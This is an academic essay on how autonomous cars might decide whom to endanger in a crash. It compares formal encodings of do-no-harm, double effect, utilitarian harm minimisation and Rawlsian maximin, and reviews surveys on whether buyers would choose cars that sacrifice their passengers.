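Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, separates doing harm from allowing it with two cases about Bob, who will die of a snake bite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path. Woollard thinks that Bob may not push the boulder but may drive on past it, although in both cases Bob can survive only if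 Victor dies. In the first case a chain of events runs from Bob's push to Victor's death, whereas in the second Bob is connected with the death only in that his car was not in the way.

### Four tests for a plan

Lindner and colleagues apply these ideas to whole plans. In the formulas below, *s*<sub>π</sub> is the final state of plan π, and *s*<sub>π</sub> ⊨ *f* means that the fact *f* holds in that state. A fact *f* is harmful if its value *u*(*f*) is negative.

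The *do-no-harm* principle permits a plan if every harm in its final state would still be there whichever of its actions the agent skipped:

$$\big(s_\pi \models f \ \wedge\ u(f) < 0\big) \ \Rightarrow\ s_{\pi'} \models f \quad \text{for all } f \text{ and all } \pi' \in \text{Skip}(\pi)$$

Skip(π) contains every plan made by replacing some of the actions in π with the empty action. The software has to try different combinations because a later action can undo the benefit of an earlier one. If a robot dresses a wound and later reopens it, the patient ends up no worse off than at the start, but would have been better off if the robot had skipped only the second action.

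The *Asimovian* principle is stricter. It takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A plan passes only if no available plan at all would have avoided the harm:

$$\big(s_\pi \models f \ \wedge\ u(f) < 0\big) \ \Rightarrow\ s_{\pi'} \models f \quad \text{for all } f \text{ and all available plans } \pi'$$

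The *do-no-instrumental-harm* principle permits harmful side effects and forbids harm as a means. To find out whether a fact *f* is a means to a goal *g*, the software keeps the plan's actions but deletes the effect *f* from one or more of them. Delete(π, *f*) contains all the plans it can make in this way. The fact is a means if the original plan reaches the goal and at least one of the altered plans does not:

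$$s_\pi \models g \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\pi'} \not\models g \ \text{ for some } \pi' \in \text{Delete}(\pi, f)$$

A plan is permissible if no harmful fact in its final state is a means to any part of the goal.

The *double-effect* principle combines this test with four other conditions:

1. No action in the plan has a negative label: *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 for every action *a*.
2. At least one goal fact is good: *u*(*g*) > 0.
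3. No goal fact is bad: *u*(*g*) < 0 for none of them.
4. The plan passes do-no-instrumental-harm.
5. The plan reaches its goal, and the values of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero: *u*(*s*<sub>π</sub>) > 0.

Conditions 2 and 3 use the agent's goals to represent its intentions. Condition 5 is weaker than utilitarianism because it requires only that the final state be good on balance, even if a better one is available.

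### The switch and the footbridge

If the bystander in the switch model pulls the lever, the final state contains one harmful fact, the death of the man on the sidetrack. Replacing the pull with the empty action sends the tram into the five men and leaves the one man alive. The pull therefore caused his death, and do-no-harm forbids it. Do-no-harm permits doing nothing because there is no action to replace. The Asimovian principle forbids both options, since each leads to at least one death that the other would have avoided.

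To apply the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, the software checks what would happen if the lever were pulled but the man did not die. The tram would still go down the sidetrack and the goal of saving the five men would still be met, so the man's death is a side effect.

In the footbridge model, pushing the big man changes his state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". If he is still on the bridge when the tram advances, it kills the five. Removing the effect "dead on the track" from the push leaves him on the bridge, so the five die and the plan fails. His death is therefore a means of saving them.

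| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last row matches most people's judgements of pulling and pushing. Both actions lead to final states with the same positive value, so condition 5 does not distinguish between the two actions. Pushing fails condition 1 because it is labelled negative, and it also fails condition 4.

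Software can report such reasons to a user. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets a user propose an alternative plan and see how its ethical verdict differs from the original's. In the paper's example, a robot lies to an elderly man to make him exercise when it could have begged him instead. After a crash, an investigator could similarly ask why a car did not steer into a barrier.

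### The fallen cyclist

These tests do not use probabilities, so we treat every collision in the worked case as certain. The goal is still to keep the cyclist unhurt, and the empty action means holding the current course and speed. The earlier encoding gave being unhurt a value of 0, which would make every plan fail condition 2 of double effect, so we now give it a value of 1 for each person.

| Principle | Brake in lane | Mount the pavement | Steer into the barrier |
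|---|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permissible unless labelled as bad | Permissible |

Do-no-harm permits braking because the car would hit the cyclist even if it did not brake. It forbids both swerves because the pedestrian and the passenger would be unhurt if the car did not swerve. The Asimovian principle forbids every option because, whichever injury results, another manoeuvre would have prevented it. It therefore gives the car no instruction.

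Both swerves pass do-no-instrumental-harm. If the software deletes the pedestrian's or the passenger's injury, the car has still left the lane and the cyclist is still unhurt. Braking also passes, because it fails to protect the cyclist and so no harm can be a means to that goal.

Braking fails the double effect test because it does not achieve the goal. Steering into the barrier meets all five conditions, and its final state is worth 1 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.75. Mounting the pavement leads to a final state worth 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1, so it also passes, unless the modeller has labelled driving on the pavement as bad.

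Permitting the pavement manoeuvre is hard to accept, because the car would spare the cyclist an injury of 0.6 by giving the pedestrian one of 0.9. As Lindner and colleagues word it, the fifth condition requires the good consequences to outweigh the bad ones sufficiently, and here they do not. The formula still permits the manoeuvre because it adds up the values of all the facts in the final state, including the safety of a passenger who was never in danger. Adding an unhurt passer-by across the street would raise the total by another 1. Comparing each manoeuvre with doing nothing would fix the problem. The pavement would then score −0.3 and the barrier +0.35, so only the barrier would pass.

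### When two causes are each enough

The tests delete combinations of actions or effects because single deletions can miss a cause. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a plan consists of switching on an electric lamp and lighting a candle to make an object in the room visible. Each action has the effect "the room is lit". Deleting this effect from only one action leaves the room lit by the other, so the object stays visible. Testing one deletion at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that lighting the room was not a means to seeing the object. Deleting the effect from both actions shows that it was.

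Deleting every occurrence would not work either. Suppose a plan includes two presses of a toggle switch. Deleting both leaves the light in the same final state as the original plan, but deleting only one changes it. The software therefore has to consider every combination of deletions, and the number of combinations roughly doubles with each additional occurrence.

This solution has a gap because the definition involves deleting only one fact at a time. The bystander on the footbridge might push two men when either would stop the tram. Each death is a separate fact, so if the software deletes one, the other man still stops the tram, and neither death counts as a means. Do-no-instrumental-harm therefore forbids pushing one man but permits pushing two. Do-no-harm still forbids pushing both, since skipping either push would save a life.

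A do-no-harm rule faces a similar difficulty when several agents cause the same harm. Suppose two autonomous cars swerve onto a pavement at the same moment and hit the same pedestrian, each hard enough to cause the injury alone. If either car had not swerved, the other would still have injured the pedestrian. A rule that checks only whether each car's own swerve leaves someone worse off therefore permits both swerves, although the pedestrian would have been safe if neither car had swerved.

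Under the *but-for test* used by lawyers, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) shows how this test fails when two factories each release enough waste to cut off a village's drinking water. The paper instead uses the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if some set of conditions that actually held was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act. Each car's swerve, together with the pedestrian's position, was enough to cause the injury, and the pedestrian's position alone was not, so both swerves are causes.

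### What counts as using someone

Foot questions how to distinguish a means from a side effect. In her example, rising water traps a party of cavers behind a fat man stuck in the cave mouth, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they only want to blast him out of the way and that his death would be a side effect. Foot calls this version of the doctrine ridiculous, but notes that the doctrine's defenders have difficulty saying how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as part of that aim.

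The footbridge model avoids the problem by combining the big man's position and his death in one fact, "dead on the track". In a more realistic model, the push would put him on the track alive and the tram would kill him when it arrived. The push would then have no harmful effect to delete, so do-no-instrumental-harm would permit it. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend this more realistic kind of model for the switch case. They object that programs in which pulling the lever directly kills someone make it equivalent to shooting them. In the footbridge case, however, the more realistic model gives the less plausible verdict.

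The same difficulty arises in Keeling's driving example, in which a car could protect a crowd by accelerating into a skidding motorcyclist. The plan requires the collision to deflect the motorcycle, but it would work just as well if the rider were unhurt. The rider's death counts as a side effect if the modeller records it separately from the deflection, and as a means if the modeller combines the two.

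*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) handles the realistic footbridge model better. It uses answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. The program traces causes forwards instead of deleting anything. An event causes the facts it brings about, and those facts help to cause any later event that requires them. Pushing the man puts him on the track, where the train hits him. This crash stops the train and so prevents a second crash with the five workmen. The program forbids any action that leads to a bad event which in turn prevents another, so it forbids the push. This rule does not forbid throwing the switch, because the switch itself diverts the train from the five and the crash on the sidetrack plays no part in saving them.

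This method also works when there is a backup cause. If Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle that Billy would otherwise have broken, she did not cause the breakage under the but-for test. Berreby and colleagues trace the chain from her throw to the broken glass and hold her responsible. Their method still depends on the modeller treating the crash as one event that both kills the man and stops the train.

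Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, test whether a harm is a means by deleting the people and objects involved in it. Their software removes every statement about the big man, finds that nothing then stops the trolley, and concludes that his death is a means. This works whether or not the model separates his position from his death. They call the definition far from perfect because it becomes unintuitive when the good and bad effects involve the same person or object. For example, if a car bruised its passenger while saving the passenger's life, the bruise would seem to count as a means, since removing the passenger leaves nobody to save.

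The three approaches also treat intentions and proportionality differently.

| | Planning tests (2019) | Answer-set program (2015) | Logic of intentions (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm is a means if | Deleting it stops the plan from reaching its goal | It leads to a good event or prevents a bad one | Removing those involved in it undoes the good effect |
| The agent intends | The stated goal | Whatever it uses as a means | What the logic derives from its beliefs and obligations |
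| Good outweighs bad if | The final state is worth more than zero | The action harms no more people than it helps | The net gain exceeds a set threshold |

Berreby and colleagues reject earlier programs in which a programmer labelled a killing as intentional or unintentional by hand. They merge the conditions about means and intentions into one because they hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. They also regard pushing as neutral in itself, so only one condition in their program rules out the footbridge plan. For proportionality, they count people and ignore the severity of injuries. In the worked case, the pedestrian's injury of 0.9 and the passenger's of 0.25 would therefore each count the same as the cyclist's.

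Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a logic with separate symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. If an agent knows that it is in the trolley situation and believes that it ought to save the people on the track, the logic derives that it intends to save them. The software then checks that the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state a condition that other formal versions of double effect lack, that the agent would prefer not to have to act at all. They leave this condition for future work because it is hard to compute.

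### A moving car has no neutral option

A do-no-harm rule always permits doing nothing, so it lets the car drive into a cyclist without braking. The rule also permits braking, but gives no reason to prefer it.

A modeller might try to register the benefit of braking by giving the cyclist three possible states: unhurt, injured and badly injured. This makes the result worse, because the test now forbids braking. The cyclist ends up "injured" if the car brakes and "badly injured" if it doesn't, so "injured" is true only if the car brakes, and braking counts as the cause of an injury. Using separate facts for "injured at all" and "badly injured" corrects this mistake, but the test still permits the car not to brake.

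The verdicts also depend on where the car would go if left alone. Suppose the road bends, so that a car holding its wheel steady would hit the barrier. Staying in the lane and braking then causes the cyclist's injury, because the car would otherwise have missed the cyclist. The passenger would be hurt even if the car did not steer towards the barrier. Do-no-harm therefore forbids staying in the lane and braking, and permits hitting the barrier, the reverse of its verdicts on a straight road. The bend changes which injury the car counts as causing, although the shape of the road seems morally irrelevant.

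Teaching notes from the University of Colorado raise the objection that a bystander at a switch chooses between doing harm and allowing it, but a car is arguably about to do harm whatever happens. Woollard supports this view with the example of a driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian and who is too frightened to swerve. The driver has not moved, but we would still say the driver did harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body.

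Nobody has quite that relationship with a driverless car, and Woollard thinks society may need new conventions for deciding whose actions the car's movements are. Those conventions should not exempt the car entirely from the constraint against doing harm. A driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road must stop if a pedestrian is trapped there, even though the passenger will die. The simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm.

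Another reply is to include omissions in the model. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) treats an omission as an event that occurs when an agent could perform an action and does not. Its effects are the opposite of the action's. Failing to brake keeps the car moving, so the program can trace the collision back to it. But a car that brakes has also failed to swerve, and each omitted swerve keeps it in the cyclist's lane. If omissions counted as much as actions, do-no-harm would forbid every manoeuvre, just as the Asimovian principle does. Berreby and colleagues keep actions and omissions separate so that an ethical rule can weigh them differently, but leave open whether it should.

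Foot's account of the tram driver gives a better answer. The car is already a danger to the cyclist, so it faces a conflict between negative duties and should do the least injury it can. When every collision is certain, it should steer into the barrier, where the harm is 0.25. Foot adds that it may matter whether the person harmed was uninvolved in the danger, which would be another reason to stay off the pavement.

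Some driving cases do offer something close to a neutral option. If a car brakes and lets Keeling's motorcyclist skid into the crowd, it allows a harm that began elsewhere. Crash algorithms that only minimise harm ignore the difference between causing and allowing harm, and *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* draws on Foot's work to argue that such factors can be ethically crucial. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to hit the motorcyclist. Woollard doubts this is so when the car is empty. People need permission to allow harm so that their bodies and belongings remain theirs to use, but an empty car has no such interest. Woollard leaves open whether hitting the motorcyclist is permissible, but if it is, regulators could require it as a condition of putting the car on the road.

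The case changes if the car has a passenger, whom it would endanger by blocking the motorcycle's path to protect the crowd. By the deletion test, any injury to the passenger would be a side effect, since the car would block the path just as well if the passenger were unhurt. The passenger could still object to the software using the car as a shield while they are inside it.

### Reading an intention off a goal

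In the planning tests, the stated goal determines what counts as intended. Changing the goal in the worked case from "the cyclist is unhurt" to "the passenger is unhurt" reverses two of the double-effect verdicts. Braking becomes permissible, because it achieves the new goal and the cyclist's injury is only a side effect. Steering into the barrier becomes forbidden, because it does not achieve the new goal. A manufacturer could get a more convenient verdict by rewording the goal.

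Many planners have no stated goal and instead minimise a cost or maximise a reward. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that intentions cannot always be worked out from such values. Most people would value winning a million dollars very highly, but few intend to do it because they know how unlikely it is. They suggest adding explicit goals to reward-based systems.

They also describe two driving systems that must each hit either a person or a dog. The systems have the same options and assign the same values to outcomes, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both hit the dog. Only the system without that intention complies with double effect, so an inspector checking compliance needs access to a system's intentions as well as its behaviour. If the system is a black box, the inspector could ask it to state its intentions, but would have to trust the answer.

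Foot's tram driver suggests a partial test of whether a car aims to hit someone. The driver would not chase the man on the track if he escaped. In simulation, engineers can move a dog or a pedestrian out of the car's path and see whether the car changes course to hit them. If it does, it was aiming at them, even if its designers specified a different goal. The test is weaker for an aim that affects the car's choice only when every option harms someone, because the car may never pursue a victim who gets away.

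## Minimising total harm

Utilitarianism disregards whether a car injures someone as a means, as a side effect or by failing to act, and compares only the results. Lindner and colleagues permit a plan π on utilitarian grounds if and only if

$$u(s_\pi) \ge u(s') \quad \text{for all reachable states } s'$$

As before, *u*(*s*<sub>π</sub>) is the total value of the plan's final state. The test forbids a plan if the agent could have reached a better state, and it permits every plan that ties for best. In the footbridge case, it makes pushing the man obligatory, even though the push itself is labelled negative. The plan's goal does not affect the verdict either, so a manufacturer cannot get a more convenient verdict by rewording the goal, as it could under double effect.

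### Expected harm

This test assumes that each plan has a known outcome. A car can only estimate the probabilities of outcomes, so designers usually replace the final value with *expected harm*, the sum of the risks to everyone, as in Goodall's severity formula. A manoeuvre is then permissible if no other has a lower expected harm.

The usual argument for minimising expected harm is that it reduces total harm in the long run. Suppose 1,000 cars face the situation in the worked case. If they all mount the pavement, they will injure about 100 pedestrians, with a total harm of 90. If they all steer into the barrier, they will injure about 800 passengers, but mildly, with a total harm of 200. If they all brake, they will injure about 500 cyclists, with a total harm of 300.

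An older act-utilitarian calculation also includes time. Jeremy, the early machine-ethics program, takes its name from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham and scores an action *a* by

$$U(a) = \sum_i I_i \times D_i \times P_i$$

*I*, *D* and *P* are the intensity, duration and probability of the pleasure or displeasure for each person *i*. If the pedestrian's injury would last twelve months, the cyclist's two and the passenger's one, multiplying each risk by its duration gives 1.08 for the pavement, 0.60 for braking and 0.20 for the barrier. The pavement goes from the best option to the worst, although the probabilities and severities are the same as before.

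Bentham's formula counts pleasures as well as pains. An autonomous car also needs to count some benefits, because a car that only minimised injuries would never drive. Motion planners therefore weigh harm against progress and comfort, and the weights determine how much risk the car takes for a faster journey.

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) adds a penalty for total risk to an existing planner, much like the "Bayes" term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, and the share of scenarios that the car completed rose from 70.7% to 78.0%. Wei and Wang also changed the network that predicts other vehicles' movements, so the ethical term may explain only part of these improvements. Harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45, which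 Wei and Wang think may be due to the weight they put on total risk.

### How the encoding changes the answer

Treating every collision as certain changes the best option in the worked case from the pavement to the barrier. In the last column below, every collision is certain, each unhurt person has a value of 1, and the injured person has a value equal to the negative of their harm.

| Manoeuvre | Expected harm | Final value if collisions are certain |
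|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.40 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.09 | 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.10 |
| Steer into the barrier | 0.20 | 1 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.75 |

The pavement changes from the best option to the worst because the second encoding leaves out the pedestrian's 90% chance of escaping unhurt. Expected harm is therefore the better guide if the probabilities are reliable.

Because each unhurt person has a value of 1, every injury lowers the final value by 1 plus the harm, however slight the injury is. If the car had a second passenger, who would suffer the same mild injury at the barrier, the final values would be 2.4 for braking, 2.1 for the pavement and 1.5 for the barrier, so the barrier would drop from best to worst. If unhurt people had a value of 0 instead, the barrier would still be best, at −0.5 against −0.6 for braking and −0.9 for the pavement. A modeller can avoid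 the distortion by giving an injured person a value of 1 minus their harm, which makes the final value the number of people minus the total harm.

### Pickering and Burnham's steering rules

In 2022, Pickering and Burnham used crash data to build a harm-minimising steering rule and compared it with a rule they called deontological. In their simulation, a car carrying up to two people brakes as it heads for a rigid barrier, and can either stay on course or steer onto another path with zero to four pedestrians. They ran the simulation at starting speeds of 12, 16 and 20 metres per second.

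Pickering and Burnham compare the two kinds of crash on a single scale with five levels of severity. A pedestrian's level depends on the speed of impact and an occupant's on how far the front of the car crumples. The penalty per person at level *n* is (*n*!)², which gives 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. For a crash between two levels, they take a weighted average of the penalties on either side and multiply it by the number of people. One person at level 4 counts as much as sixteen at level 3. They chose this steep curve to keep the car away from severe collisions, so their rule minimises a total weighted heavily towards severe harm rather than a plain sum of injuries.

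The scale also favours the people in the car. For occupants, level 3 corresponds to about 0.58 metres of crumpling, which Pickering and Burnham still class as low risk. For pedestrians, it corresponds to an impact at about 56 km/h. In the British study of 108 collisions, every pedestrian hit at 50 to 60 km/h was severely injured or died.

The "utilitarian" rule steers the car onto whichever path does less harm. The "deontological" rule never changes the car's course, so the car always hits the barrier. With nobody in the car, both rules send it into the barrier, which harms no one. With people on board, the utilitarian rule results in less total harm across the 15 combinations of speed and number of pedestrians.

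| Total cost over 15 cases | Lowest-cost rule | Never change course |
|---|---|---|
| One occupant, as published | 1,096 | 1,406 |
| One occupant, corrected | 1,346 | 1,822 |
| Two occupants, as published | 1,531 | 2,150 |
| Two occupants, corrected | 2,386 | 4,368 |

The published occupant costs at 20 metres per second need correcting because they do not follow from the formula. With two occupants, the car crumples by 0.687 metres, about 71% of the way from level 3 to level 4. The cost per occupant should be 0.29 × 36 + 0.71 × 576, or about 417. The published figure is 195, which results from swapping the two weights. The error affects a decision in the paper's main example, where the car must hit either the barrier with two occupants or two pedestrians. Hitting the barrier should cost 834 rather than 390, and hitting the pedestrians costs 476, so under the rule the car should steer into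 the pedestrians.

Pickering and Burnham scored both rules on the quantity that the utilitarian rule minimises, so that rule was bound to do better. The size of its advantage depends on the severity scale and on whether the other rule is a reasonable competitor.

### Whether Kant would hold the course

Pickering and Burnham attribute the rule "never change course" to Kant, but it is not a fair reading of him. Kant's tests apply to maxims, which include a reason for acting, and this rule includes none. The only work by Kant in their reference list is the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which is mainly about the limits of knowledge. The rule also does not follow from Lindner and colleagues' deontological principle, which forbids steering only if a modeller has labelled steering as bad.

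The rule is hardest to defend when the other path is empty, because the car then drives its occupants into a barrier it could avoid without hurting anybody. A Kantian would have a good reason to steer, since Kant recognises a duty to help others and nothing here conflicts with it. The rule could also send an empty car into a group of pedestrians in its original lane.

A more reasonable rule would be to stay on course unless the other path is clear. This is close to Lawlor's view that a car may swerve only if doing so imposes no risk on others. On the corrected figures, this rule has a total cost of 1,458 with one occupant and 3,494 with two. It removes about three quarters of the utilitarian rule's advantage with one occupant and just under half with two. The rest of the advantage comes from cases in which a car following the utilitarian rule deliberately steers into pedestrians, which many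 deontologists object to.

### Steering towards people with better protection

Goodall objects that a car minimising harm would aim for whoever is best protected. Suppose it must steer towards one of two motorcyclists, with a 0.5 probability of hitting the one it chooses. If the harm is 0.5 to the rider with a helmet and 0.7 to the one without, the risks are 0.25 and 0.35, so the car steers towards the rider with the helmet. It would likewise choose to hit the car with the better safety rating. People would therefore be more likely to be hit because they had paid for safety.

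With better data, the same problem would arise for traits people don't choose. Goodall cites an analysis of US fatal crashes in which a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognise faces and aimed to minimise harm would therefore tend to steer towards young men.

A utilitarian can reply that the policy might discourage people from wearing helmets, and that the resulting injuries count towards the total too. On this view, the rule with the best results would forbid cars to take helmets into account. But this reply depends on riders reacting to a situation that will almost never happen, in which a car has to choose between two motorcyclists. A helmet helps in every kind of crash, so a sensible rider would keep wearing one. The policy would be unfair to that rider even if it never changed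 anyone's behaviour.

Designers can instead leave helmets out of the harm estimate, as Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and gender. The car would then treat the two riders equally but would sometimes cause a worse injury than necessary. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but it means accepting that total harm is not the only thing that matters.

Goodall proposes minimising overall damage within widely accepted rules, one of which is to protect vulnerable road users first. This rule works well when the choice is between a cyclist and a car. Between two motorcyclists, the rule taken literally would again protect the one without a helmet, so it has to define vulnerability by type of road user.

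It is sometimes fair to put a risk on someone because they are well protected. In the worked case, when collisions are certain, hitting the barrier does the least harm because the car shields its passenger. The passenger benefits from the journey that created the danger, so they have less reason to complain than a motorcyclist whom the car chooses to hit because they are wearing a helmet.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

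A harm-minimising car may sacrifice its own passenger, which could put off buyers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), using six online surveys of US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

| Study | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether a car should kill its one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought sacrificing the passenger more moral |
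| 2 | 451 | The same choice with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each car, imagining a family member on board (scale to 100) | Median of 19 for the harm-minimising car and 50 for the self-protective one |
| 4 | 267 | How to divide 100 points among algorithms | Sacrificing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
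| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such a law | Median of 21 with the law and 59 without |

Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people want others to drive harm-minimising cars but want to ride in self-protective ones themselves. A law could require harm-minimising software, but it might delay the switch to safer vehicles. Suppose autonomous cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and harm-minimising software would prevent 10 more. A law that delayed the cars by one year would take a century to make up for the lives lost. A utilitarian regulator might therefore allow self-protective cars, because deaths caused by the delay also count towards total harm.

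Later surveys found a smaller gap. Morita and Managi (2019), in *Causes of Social Dilemma*, analysed 14,829 responses to similar questions from people in Japan. The average likelihood of buying was 38.8 out of 100 for the harm-minimising car and 41.9 for the self-protective one. People who were more confident that autonomous cars would reduce accidents tended to express stronger moral approval of sacrificing the passenger, but also a stronger relative preference for buying the self-protective car. This suggests that the dilemma may not fade as the cars prove safe.

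Sui (2023) surveyed 460 people in China for *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*. While 56% would design a utilitarian car, only 44% would buy one. For a self-protective car, the figures were 39% and 42%. A hybrid was far more popular, with 77% willing to buy it. It protects its passenger first, but saves the larger number when only pedestrians are at risk. Everyone saw the options in the same order, with the hybrid last, which may have increased its support.

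People can also approve of a particular sacrifice without accepting the principle behind it. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes to choose between the lives of up to five passengers and up to five pedestrians. Most choices saved the larger number, but only 20% of respondents chose that way every time. When nobody was to blame, the average respondent would sacrifice a lone pedestrian only if it saved at least about four passengers.

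In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik argue that the original surveys produced the dilemma by asking people to imagine themselves only as passengers. In their first experiment, 300 people divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing its passenger, and one that would kill ten pedestrians. Those who imagined being the passenger put about £10,000 less on the car that would swerve than on the other, while those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put about £30,000 more on it.

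This shows that framing matters a great deal, but it does not remove the dilemma. Car buyers are also pedestrians, but the cars that endanger them on foot are mostly other people's. Someone who wants protection in both roles would do best to buy a car that protects its passengers and hope that everyone else buys cars that minimise total harm. Considering both roles gives people a reason to support a common rule, but that is a different decision from which car to buy.

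Crash ethics may also matter less to buyers than these surveys suggest. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between cars that differed in price, accident risk, legal liability, personalisation and whom they protected. Whether a car protected its driver or pedestrians had no significant effect on their choices on average, although men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. Participants strongly preferred cars with a lower accident risk and cars for which the manufacturer or software developer was liable.

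## Distributing risk between road users

A car that minimises total harm does so regardless of who bears it. By that rule, a manoeuvre that gives ten people a small risk each is no better than one that puts the same total risk on a single cyclist. Several philosophers and engineers think the distribution matters too. Most of them start from *maximin*, the principle of making the worst-off person's position as good as possible. The political philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a book about the basic rules of a society.

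### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

Rawls imagines people negotiating those rules from an *original position*, behind a *veil of ignorance* that hides from each person their own wealth, talents and place in society. They can't favour rules that suit the rich, for example, because they don't know whether they are rich. Rawls argues that they would choose by maximin, since any of them might turn out to be among the worst off.

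The philosopher Derek Leben applied the idea to collisions in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates everyone's probability of survival under each available action. It then takes the action that a self-interested person would agree to without knowing whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. A blog post on the paper, Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), sets out the calculation:

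1. Find the lowest survival probability under each action.
2. Choose the action for which this number is highest.
3. If actions tie, set the tied value aside and compare the next-lowest ones. If they still tie when only one value is left, choose at random.

In the post's example, four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 0.05 probability of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 probability of survival. In either case, everyone else has a 0.99 probability. The lowest probability is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, so the car brakes. On average, 1.19 of the five people would survive, compared with 3.97 if the car swerved. The car thus gives up 2.78 expected survivors to raise the lowest probability by 0.04. If the 0.05 and 0.01 were swapped, it would swerve.

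In the worked case, one minus the risk can serve as a proxy for survival. The lowest values are then 0.70 for braking, 0.91 for the pavement and 0.80 for the barrier, so the car mounts the pavement. Minimising total risk gives the same result, because each manoeuvre endangers only one person. The two rules give different results if three pedestrians are on the pavement, each facing a risk of 0.09. Their total risk of 0.27 exceeds the barrier's 0.20, so minimising total risk now favours the barrier, but Leben's car still mounts the pavement because the lowest value there remains 0.91.

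The tie-breaking method can change whom the car hits. Suppose the car must hit either one pedestrian or five, and each pedestrian has a 0.05 probability of survival if hit and 0.99 if not. The lowest probability is 0.05 in both options, so they tie. If the car then discards every 0.05, only 0.99s remain, and it chooses at random between hitting one person and hitting five. If it instead discards one 0.05 from each option, the first has none left and the second has four, so the car hits the one pedestrian. Keeling reads Leben as proposing the second method, which economists call *leximin*, and notes that it favours the greater number in such cases.

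### Whether people behind the veil would choose maximin

Philosophical Disquisitions reports Leben's reply to the objection that survival is not all that matters, since a child has more years to lose than an old man. Leben suggests that designers could include a measure such as quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments. Cars would then need everyone's score before a crash, and according to the post, collecting those scores would cause serious social harm.

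Maximin also favours whoever is most likely to die, which might tempt people to protect themselves less. Leben answers, much as in the case of motorcycle helmets, that such dilemmas are too rare to change behaviour much. Maximin would still be unfair to people who take precautions.

The most serious objection is that the car in the example kills more people. Leben answers that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. This is true, but the same answer could be used to defend almost any rule. He also suggests that people who did not know which of the five they were might prefer maximin.

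That seems doubtful if they know there are five. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would have a 24% chance of survival if the car braked and a 79% chance if it swerved, so a self-interested person would want it to swerve. Rawls rules out this calculation by assuming that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities. That assumption is easier to accept for a whole society than for a car whose software has already counted the pedestrians and estimated their chances of survival.

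Keeling rejects Leben's algorithm by appealing to a standard axiom of decision theory. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, there must be some gamble they prefer to B that almost certainly gives A but carries a tiny chance of C. For example, people who cross a quiet road to pick up a banknote accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain. Maximin violates this axiom. Suppose one policy gives a million people a survival probability of 0.99 and one further person 0.49, while another gives everyone 0.50. Maximin selects the second policy, although someone behind the veil would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting from it.

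Keeling also questions the parallel with Rawls, whose negotiators distribute *primary goods*, things that people want whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival may be only a chance of getting one.

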